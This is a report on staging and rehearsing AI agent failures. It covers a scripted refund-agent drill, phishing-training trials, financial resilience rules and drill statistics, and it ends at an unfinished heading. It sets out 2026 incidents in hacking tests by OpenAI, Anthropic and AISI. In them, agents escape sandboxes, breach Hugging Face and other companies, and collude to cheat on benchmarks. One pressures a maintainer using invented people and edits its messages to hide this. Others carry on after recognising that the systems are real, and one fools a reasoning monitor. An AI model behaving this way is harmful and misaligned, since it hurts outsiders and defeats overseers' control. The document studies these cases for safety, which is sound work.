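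This exercise is for the shop whose refund agent has a daily cap of $2,000. It takes place in a test copy of the shop with fictional customers, and no money moves. A script replaces the agent and follows a fixed list of actions, without a model, so the shop can later repeat exactly the same mistake. The script pays a $20 refund every 90 seconds, as the agent might on a busy day, and every fourth payment repeats an earlier one. Its activity report lists one refund per customer, much as most of the agents in Li's study reported success after repeating an action.

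An automatic check compares refunds with orders every 15 minutes. The shop predicts that this check will alert its staff within 30 minutes of the first duplicate. The shop expects them to revoke the agent's access to payments within another 10 minutes and correct all the accounts within two hours after that. It also expects them to trace at least 95% of the refunds, linking each one to an order and to the credential that authorised it.

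**Roles.** An exercise leader starts the script and can stop it at any time. A safety observer watches the real shop, and two timekeepers record what people see and do. The responders are an engineer on call, a finance clerk and a customer service employee. They know that an exercise will happen that week, but not when it will start or what will go wrong. The engineer who built the agent is unavailable, as the approvers were in Google's earthquake exercise.

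**Staged events.** The leader prepares these in advance:

| When | What happens | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The script starts to pay refunds, and the first duplicate follows at 10:06 | Whether the automatic check alerts someone who can respond |
| 10:45 | An actor writes as a customer who has received the money twice | Whether customer service knows whom to tell |
| When staff stop the agent's program | The payments continue from a second copy that uses the same credential | Whether staff check that the payments have stopped |
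| When staff revoke the credential | A manager asks which customers are affected | Whether the records are good enough to trace the refunds |

The leader ends the exercise if any payment or message reaches a real customer, if a real problem needs one of the responders, or if the script is still paying refunds at noon. The leader checks that the stop switch works before the exercise starts.

Suppose the automatic check flags the first duplicate at 10:15, but the alert goes only to the absent engineer. The customer service employee reads the actor's message at 10:45 and asks the finance clerk, who finds more duplicates at 10:51. The on-call engineer stops the agent's program at 11:00, but the second copy keeps paying. The engineer does not have permission to revoke the credential, and a colleague with permission does not manage to revoke it until 11:14. At 14:14 the staff declare the accounts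 correct, but the leader's list includes two duplicates that they have overlooked.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice, from the first duplicate | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Time to revoke access, from noticing | 10 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Time to restore the accounts, from revoking access | 2 hours | 3 hours, with two errors left |
| Share of refunds traced | At least 95% | 42 of 49 (86%) |

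The script made 12 duplicate payments before it lost access. If the staff had met the first two targets, it would have made seven, so the delay cost only $100. The daily cap would not have stopped it until 12:30. The more useful findings are two latent weaknesses: the alerts go to one person, and the engineer on call cannot revoke the credential.

The 45-minute figure also overstates the organisation's readiness, because staff noticed the problem only after the actor's message. A real customer might have kept quiet and spent the money. The timekeepers should therefore record how staff noticed the problem as well as when.

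The exercise has a prediction but no control, so the leader could run the script on another morning without any duplicates. If the staff revoked the credential again, they would be reacting to the exercise rather than to a mistake, and might switch off a healthy agent in real life. Once the shop has redirected the alerts and changed the permissions, it should repeat the original exercise to check the repairs, then try a different mistake.

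### What phishing trials say about rehearsal

We have much more evidence about another kind of workplace drill, the simulated phishing email. Real phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Many companies send their staff imitations, and anyone who falls for one immediately sees a training page.

A trial at UC San Diego Health tested how well phishing training works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 employees, whom the organisation had randomly divided into five groups. Each employee received one imitation phishing email a month for eight months. Employees in four of the groups saw a training page if they clicked on a link, with a different kind of page for each group. The control group saw an ordinary error message.

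Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the control group. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the odds of clicking runs from 5% to 14%. But it is very small compared with the differences between the emails. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about holiday policy.

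Other trials were no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of another company for 15 months and showed a training page to a random half of them. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, while the untrained half took 2,155. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, so false confidence may partly explain the difference. In a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training helped a little, but according to Ho and colleagues, an email that only warned employees of the consequences of failing again helped just as much.

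In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) trained staff at a financial technology company before sending imitation phishing emails. Among 12,511 employees, the training had no significant effect on clicks or on reports of suspicious messages, though the control group was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. An early poster on the same research, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, had announced that interactive training increased reporting by 37%. A company that judges its drills by the first promising result could likewise overestimate their benefit.

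The results at UC San Diego Health were weak partly because most people received very little training. Those who did not click saw no training page that month. Of those who saw one, 37% to 51% closed it at once, depending on the type of page, and employees completed only 24% of all training sessions. After completing an interactive session, people had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had left one unfinished, but the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

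A drill without consequences may encourage carelessness. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 phishing drills involving 19,341 university employees. Those who clicked in one drill clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Much of this difference arose because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for that in several ways, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar tricks, and it largely disappeared when the page explicitly urged people to report suspicious messages.

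These trials bear only partly on agent game days. Phishing training tries to change how one person reacts to a message in a few seconds, while a game day tests whether several people can work together for hours. Much of a game day's benefit also comes from repairs to alerts, permissions and procedures, which keep working even if the staff forget what they learned. The small effect of phishing training therefore does not show that game days are ineffective, but it is a reason not to assume that a drill alone will make staff handle the next agent incident better.

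The phishing research provides more evidence about noticing. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of employees' reports arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them very probably within five minutes. "Very probably" fits 25 reports better than eight. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

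A phishing email may reach 100 inboxes, but perhaps only one customer and one clerk ever see a duplicate refund, so a company cannot count on one of many people noticing it. People are also poor at spotting their own mistakes. Among employees who fell for a simulated phishing email and saw no training page, only 6% reported the email immediately.

### What financial regulators test

Banks and insurers already have to show that they could withstand serious disruption. In the UK, they do this partly by setting impact tolerances. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) defines an impact tolerance as the level beyond which disruption to an important service could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. A firm has to express it as a length of time and can add other measures. A bank might decide that customers must be able to make payments again within 24 hours.

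The rules came into force in March 2022, and firms had until 31 March 2025 to identify their important services and test whether they could stay within their tolerances. Firms must also reassess themselves every year. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) reports good progress a year after the deadline, but says many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyberattack or a major outage at a supplier.

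An impact tolerance applies whatever caused the disruption, so it would cover an agent taking down a bank's payments. *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach* (Wiles, 2026) reports the FCA's view that its existing rules on governance, controls and consumer protection already cover AI. Quiet errors are harder for a tolerance to cover. If the refund shop were a bank with a 24-hour tolerance, it would have passed comfortably, because refunds remained available and staff declared the accounts correct after about four hours. A bank that wanted its tolerance to cover such errors could add a limit on the number of wrong payments. The rules apply to financial firms, so they would not cover the shop or most companies that use agents.

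Regulators also test defences by imitating real attackers. The FCA uses CBEST, in which testers attack a financial firm's live systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires selected financial firms to undergo similar threat-led penetration tests, normally at least once every three years. Testers might trick a bank's agent into revealing a password, but these tests aren't meant to cover mistakes an agent makes without an attacker. DORA also requires yearly tests of systems that support important functions, and a firm could include an agent error in those. Alston Privacy describes DORA as highly prescriptive, while the UK gives firms more freedom in how they achieve resilience but is less tolerant if they fail.

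New UK rules on reporting incidents start on 18 March 2027. *UK*, a summary by the law firm HFW, says a reportable incident can be one event or several linked events that disrupt a firm's operations. An agent error could qualify if it were disruptive enough. Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties* adds that firms will have a 24-hour deadline and should not wait until an impact tolerance is breached before treating an event as an incident. Regulators could therefore learn of some agent errors even when a bank recovers quickly.

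The Bank of England has begun to study AI agents directly, but mainly in markets. Its deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote to Parliament in April 2026 to deny that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's simulations would focus on herding, in which many agents make similar trades at once. In November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank warned that autonomous systems could worsen market swings. These simulations may reveal a danger that no bank could find alone, but they don't test whether a bank's staff would notice a faulty refund.

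The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 stress test of how firms cope with disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the Bank's work on sophisticated cyber incidents. A separate exercise will test how the financial authorities coordinate when several such incidents happen at once. A bank that passed both would have good evidence that it could recover from an attack, but it would still need its own exercise to find out who can revoke an agent's credentials in the middle of the night.

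Some companies have rehearsed parts of an agent failure. Imoto's 2026 experiments and the deliberate rule-breaking described in *When Errors Become Narratives* both tested whether safeguards around agents worked. A full game day would also involve the people who have to respond, including those outside the engineering team.

### What twenty successful drills prove

Suppose that a company holds 20 agent drills and its staff meet every target. It would be natural to conclude that they almost never fail. But if each drill has the same independent chance *p* of failure, the usual 95% limit on *p* is the value at which 20 passes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

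(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The staff could therefore still fail about 14% of such drills, or one in seven. With quarterly exercises, as AWS recommends, it would take five years to collect even this much evidence:

| Drills passed without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Time needed with four drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | A little over a year |
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 years |
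| 20 | 14% | 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | About 15 years |
| 299 | 1% | About 75 years |

By the time a company had completed 59 quarterly drills, many of its staff would have left and it would have replaced its agents several times, so the early results would be weak evidence of its current readiness. A single failure also makes a large difference. If a company passed 19 out of 20 drills, its true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

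The calculation also assumes that all the drills are equally difficult, and phishing drills are not. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of employees avoided seven imitation emails and then fell for the eighth. A company could appear to improve by staging easier failures over time. If UC San Diego Health had sent the email about holiday policy first and the one about an Outlook password last, its failure rate would have fallen from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. To measure improvement fairly, a company could prepare several drills of similar difficulty and run them in random order, or give the same drill to teams with and without the training it wants to evaluate.

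Recording times gives more information than counting passes, but an average can be misleading when there are only a few drills. If staff notice the mistake after 10, 12, 15, 18 and 145 minutes in five drills, the average is 40 minutes, which is not close to any of the five times. In the refund example, the slowest response would allow 25 duplicates, while each of the others would allow at most four. The company should look at every result and find out what happened in the slow case.

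Allspaw argues that people negotiate measures such as the average time to repair rather than observe them. After a real outage, engineers may disagree about when it started or when service returned to normal. A drill partly avoids this problem because the leader knows the exact time of the first error and has a full list of the agent's actions. Allspaw also argues that such figures do not measure how well people adapt to something they have not foreseen, and this criticism still applies to drills.

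Companies can collect evidence faster by practising parts of the response separately. Revoking a test credential takes minutes, so the shop could do it once a week, with a different employee each time. After 59 straight successes, which would take a little over a year, it could be fairly confident that staff fail at this step less than 5% of the time. This would not show that they could recognise the mistake or correct the accounts, and the shop would still need the full exercise to find problems between the steps.

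### When staff prepare only for the drill

Staff can prepare for a game day without cheating. Amazon warned its staff months ahead so that they would remove weaknesses before the exercise, and those repairs would also help in a real disaster. Google told staff three or four months ahead which week or month the exercise would take place. Preparation becomes a problem when it improves the result of the drill but not the response to a real incident. In the shop, for example, a clerk might check every refund by hand during the week of the exercise and stop the following Monday.

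Targets can have the same effect. If managers reward staff for revoking access quickly, their safest choice is to switch off the agent at the slightest doubt, and customers with legitimate claims will wait longer for their money. The exercise without duplicates would expose this. Managers who punish slow responses also give people a reason to find out in advance what the drill will be. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs. At Google, departments that had investigated earlier outages without blaming individuals were the most willing to take part.

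Varying the exercises makes it harder for staff to prepare for only one of them. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long phishing programme that never sent anyone the same imitation email twice and varied when in the month the emails arrived. An agent programme could similarly follow a drill on duplicate refunds with one on a wrong price or a message sent to the wrong customer. The shop would then learn whether its staff can recognise an unfamiliar mistake, though it would need to repeat the original drill occasionally to check that the repairs still work.

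The best way to check whether a drill's results carry over is to compare them with ordinary working days. The shop could measure how long staff take to notice the small, real mistakes its agent makes between drills. If they find staged duplicates in 15 minutes but real ones after three days, the drill mostly measures how closely people watch when they expect a test. Unannounced drills would narrow the gap, but staff may not have agreed to covert tests.

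## Tests in which live agents acted against outsiders

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant on 26 April 1986 happened during a safety test. Staff were checking whether a turbine slowing down after a power cut could keep the cooling pumps running until the diesel generators took over. Grid controllers had asked for a delay, so the test fell to a night shift that had hardly prepared for it. The plan required the reactor to produce at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the staff went ahead at about 200, with several safety systems switched off. An operator then pressed the emergency shutdown button, but because of a design flaw the control rods at first sped up the reaction. More than 100,000 people who had nothing to do with the test had to leave their homes that year.

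*Minimize Blast Radius*, by Netflix's engineers, cites this disaster. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed that their tests of AI agents had also affected outsiders, though with far milder results. They were measuring how well agents could hack into computer systems, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. These were live agent tests, in which a real model chooses its own actions, and some of the agents acted against real companies and people.

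### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production systems. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own agents. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and had gone to Hugging Face to look for the solutions.

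OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. But the agents could fetch software packages through an internal service, and that service could reach the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it and got out. The technical report that OpenAI published in August, together with Hugging Face's accounts, gives this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
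|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they leave it running |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down the package service, and staff discover that agents have taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests after repairs |
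| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are probably investigating the same incident |

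Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces a summary of Hugging Face's investigation, which recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11 July. The dates differ because the agents first took over an outside machine and launched the attack from there. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) explains that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left that machine open to the public. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own systems. This fits OpenAI's dates, since about 58 hours passed between the first confirmed leak on 11 July and the last recorded action.

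*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also places the end of the intrusion on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. OpenAI first announced that its own security team had discovered the activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, which came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. The alert concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and the link to Hugging Face emerged only during the investigation that followed.

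### The alert on 27 June

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to leave messages for one another and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later agents entered Hugging Face.

Stopping the run that day might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI paused its hacking tests after the outage in early July and repaired the flaw it had found. When the tests resumed, the agents found another way out by early the next morning. A longer pause would have helped only if someone had used it to ask why agents kept attacking the package service and what else they might try.

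A team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not understand that the agents were working together. Reason would call this a latent condition, because several employees each knew part of what had happened and no rule ensured that the information reached someone with the authority to keep the tests switched off.

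In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI adds that it already had software to check agents' written reasoning for signs of danger, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made the software better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert would also have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the run continue.

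### Why the agents kept going

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI had also given the agents an unusually large amount of computation and had trained the main model, which it never intended to release, to be persistent. Agents that could not solve a task therefore had plenty of time to look for another way to succeed.

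Many of the agents already had the answers when they attacked Hugging Face. They had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had found the answer by the proper method, so they kept looking for material that would help them pass that check despite cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI preparing the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the shared messages to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigation covers 26 June to 13 July, so it is not an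 independent check on what OpenAI knew in May or on the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

The agents obtained passwords and keys for many of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to the tests. They also used other people's accounts on four outside services. The damage could have been much worse. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, found that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to its cloud systems, they asked for a simulation instead of the real action. Some other agents read the messages and declined to take part. Both helped Hugging Face, but OpenAI had not set either as a limit.

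The incident revealed weaknesses at Hugging Face too. The intrusion took place mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse records of the attack, the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises other companies to have such a model ready.

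### Anthropic's open connections

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents. It found a fourth in August, among records that its first search had missed.

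In all four, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that it had no internet access, but an error in an environment built by Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The four incidents took place over seven runs:

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | The public software registry removed the package after about an hour |
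| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic discovered the January incident in August |

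The two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. One weakness the intrusions exposed was at the security company, whose scanner apparently treated packages from the public registry as safe to install. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection either, although someone could have found it before any test by trying to open a web page from inside the environment.

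Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. This rate is not the risk that an agent will attack outsiders once it can reach the internet, because to estimate that, Anthropic would have to count only the runs with an open connection. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious as these four.

### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

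Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models repeatedly wrote the same in their reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real systems by mistake. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three then known, had stopped by itself.

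In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw, a method similar to ROGUE-AI's. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed individual results from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

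Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The research model's decision to stop was encouraging, but it may have been luck, because the model carried on attacking from most of the points where the researchers restarted it.

The open connection still matters under the revised explanation, because Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's environment had been properly isolated. As in the Replit rebuild, the harm had two necessary causes, here the open connection and a model that would use it. The revision does change what Anthropic has to repair. A more accurate prompt might correct a mistaken belief, but a reckless model could cause trouble again after any other configuration error.

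In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how often they would do the same to a real company.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

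In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. Another person suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no lasting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases little except human vigilance prevented it.

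On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff were reading the agent's records within minutes, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned actions had started three days earlier, on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI admits it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

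Some of the tasks also contained an error that led the agent to conclude there was no solution within the rules. These errors cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary.

The published figures suggest that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included an unsanctioned action, as did one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These are poor estimates of how either model generally behaves, because the runs influenced each other. Later agents found public messages in which an earlier one offered to cooperate and explained how to use its accounts. The ten runs with unsanctioned actions are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be.

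### The three cases side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended limit | A sandbox without direct internet access | A simulation without internet access | A sandbox protecting AISI's own systems, with the internet open |
| How it failed | Agents broke out through the package service | A configuration error left the internet open | The sandbox held, but nothing restricted what agents did online |
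| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI six days later | Anthropic, while searching old records | AISI's security team; a maintainer separately rejected the code |
| Time to stop | 22 days after the June alert, or about five and a half hours after the July one | The tests stopped on the first day of the review, up to six months after the incidents | Within an hour of the alert, but three days after the first action |
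| Harm to outsiders | Stolen credentials, private code and data, and the cost of a large investigation | Unauthorised access to several organisations' systems, copied data and deleted records | Attempts to deceive real people, but no lasting harm found |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation, monitoring of agents' reasoning and clearer authority to stop tests | Live blocking, checks of the sandbox and rules for partners | Finer control of internet access and live monitoring |

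AISI reacted fastest once warned, but its good result depended partly on a stranger's judgement. Anthropic's models may have done the most lasting damage to a single victim's data, since one company lost records, but their attacks were small compared with the one on Hugging Face. No single measure ranks the three failures. Measuring response time from the alert can also be misleading. AISI took an hour by that measure, but its agents had been contacting real people for days.

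All three organisations have introduced live monitoring. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the tests if they receive one of the most serious alerts and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule might still have failed on 27 June, because staff knew the activity was real but did not consider it a reason to stop. OpenAI is therefore also defining which kinds of behaviour require action, including unauthorised cooperation between agents.

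The 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place over about 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. At that rate, agents would take about 80 more actions during a 30-minute wait. Most actions in the attack failed, but a few successful ones were enough to get the agents in.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence. It now has software that can block an attempted escape, end the run and alert a person. It also asks its partners to check that a task has a solution and to write limits as instructions. If the internet connection is open by mistake, "you do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still sets a clear limit.

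Anthropic's tests of its monitors also showed a problem with relying on agents' reasoning. One of its newer monitors, which reads that reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. The live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour. OpenAI reports much better results from monitoring its own agents' reasoning. Even so, a stop condition based on an agent's actions, such as opening any connection to an unapproved address, would be safer than one based on its explanation.

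AISI and Anthropic have both searched for older cases. AISI had scanned about 40,000 past records by the time of its disclosure, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Without such searches, a test can appear to have gone well only because nobody has looked at what the agent did.

### Experiments without limits

Each test had a purpose and a way of measuring success, but it measured whether agents could hack, not whether the sandbox would contain them or staff would react in time. As tests of containment and staff response, they resembled chaos experiments without a prediction, a control group or a stop condition. The organisations did not choose how many outsiders to expose. AISI had allowed internet access but had not foreseen attacks on real people, and the others had not expected to expose any outsiders.

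An unexpected connection between services also spread the damage, as it had in some of Netflix's experiments. OpenAI intended its runs to be separate, but they all used the same package service, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. At AISI, a public website connected agents in the same way. These connections made the tests more dangerous and less useful, because an agent that succeeds with another agent's notes does not show what it could have done by itself. Giving every run its own package service would have addressed both problems at OpenAI.

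The records were much better than those from PocketOS. Investigators had most of the agents' commands and reasoning, and Anthropic could restart its models to test an explanation, so it was possible to correct the first account of the Mythos 5 incident. But good records do not remove the need to limit exposure. The security technologist Bruce Schneier compared the OpenAI incident with the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988 and had also begun as an experiment. He asked why nobody had brought charges.

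Some of the affected companies learned about real weaknesses, which a chaos engineer might have found with the company's agreement and its staff ready to intervene. Hugging Face instead had to investigate thousands of actions by an unknown attacker. Netflix had to repair whatever its own experiments broke, which gave its engineers a good reason to keep the faults small. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI left much of the first response to people who did not know a test was taking place.

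### Hacking tests and ordinary agents

The rates in these tests are not a sound estimate for a drill with an ordinary business agent. All three organisations had asked the agents to break into something, whereas an agent that handles refunds has no reason to scan 9,000 computers as part of its job. The tasks were also often very hard or impossible, and the organisations had removed safeguards that customers normally get.

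In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in production could reduce its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. If an agent went out of bounds in one run in five, a hundredfold reduction would bring that down to one in 500. OpenAI measured this on ExploitGym, so the rate in office work could be lower still. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that the automatic checks in its coding products would have blocked two of them.

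But filters that look for hacking might not detect an agent paying the same refund twice. Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 to selected partners without its hacking filters, and at the end of August it was still preparing rules for how those partners may use the model. The PocketOS agent was an ordinary coding product doing an ordinary task.

The tests show that capable agents can get past a boundary that their operators trust, and that staff may see warning signs without stopping them. They do not show how often this would happen in a drill at a shop or a bank. To estimate that, a company would need to run its own agent many times on its own tasks, with the usual safeguards on and no way to reach real customers, and count the runs in which the agent tried to go beyond its task, whether or not it succeeded.

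## Conditions for staging agent errors on purpose

A shop can test whether its staff would notice a duplicate refund by using a script that copies the mistake, without running its real refund agent. The script is safer, but it tests only mistakes that somebody has thought of. The shop still has to run the real agent to count how often it goes beyond its task.

### Scripted errors and live agents

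Engineers can read a whole scripted error before they run it, add up its payments and list every account it will touch. They can also run the same actions again after a repair. But they probably would never have thought to script what the PocketOS agent did.

A script also does not adapt. If staff revoke its credential, it stops, whereas an agent might look for another. A scripted drill can therefore make staff seem better at stopping an agent than they are. The organisers can give the script a second credential to try, but this again covers only a reaction they have foreseen.

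A live agent can find a route that nobody considered, but that also means nobody can list its actions in advance. The organisers can only limit what it can reach, and such limits were inadequate in the tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

Suppose an agent uses a credential from outside its task in one run out of 100. The chance of seeing this at least once in 100 independent live runs is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%, and in 300 runs it is about 95%. Once engineers have seen the route, they can script it. If they then tighten the access rule, one run of the script can show whether the rule blocks that route. With the live agent alone, they would need about 300 more clean runs to conclude that the behaviour now occurs less than 1% of the time. It makes sense to look for unknown routes with live agents and check the repairs with scripts, but engineers still need some live runs afterwards, because an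 agent that finds one route closed may take another.

### The Agents of Chaos study

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a live test among volunteers. They set up six agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a private chat server. The agents could run any command on their machines, and some had full administrator rights. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

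The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, a researcher told a colleague's agent, Ash, a fictional password and then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and proposed resetting its email account instead. After the researcher approved this twice, Ash erased its own email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

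Ash also gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine of them. A second agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email but disclosed it when someone asked for the whole message. The number belonged to an invented person, so this disclosure harmed nobody.

An engineer might have scripted an agent deleting the wrong email, but would be unlikely to script one destroying its email setup and leaving the email in place. The test also had effects outside the laboratory. The day after the reset, Ash's owner asked it to summarise what had happened and post about it, and Ash did so on Moltbook, a public social network for agents. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. The researchers learned of this from outside acquaintances. The harm was trivial, but the virtual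 machines had confined only the agents' files and commands, not what the agents told other people.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often they occur. The agents mostly acted on requests from people, who were often trying to cause trouble, and many scheduled tasks never ran because of bugs. The study therefore provides little evidence about the mistakes an agent makes during ordinary, unsupervised work. It also did not measure how quickly an organisation would notice them.

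No one could repeat the study exactly, either. The agents could rewrite their own instructions and memory files, and the researchers updated the agents' software on 10 February, during the study. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 file edits by three of the agents over 22 days. Each of those agents ended with different files than it started with, so a failure in the second week may have depended on something the agent wrote in the first.

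### A graded procedure

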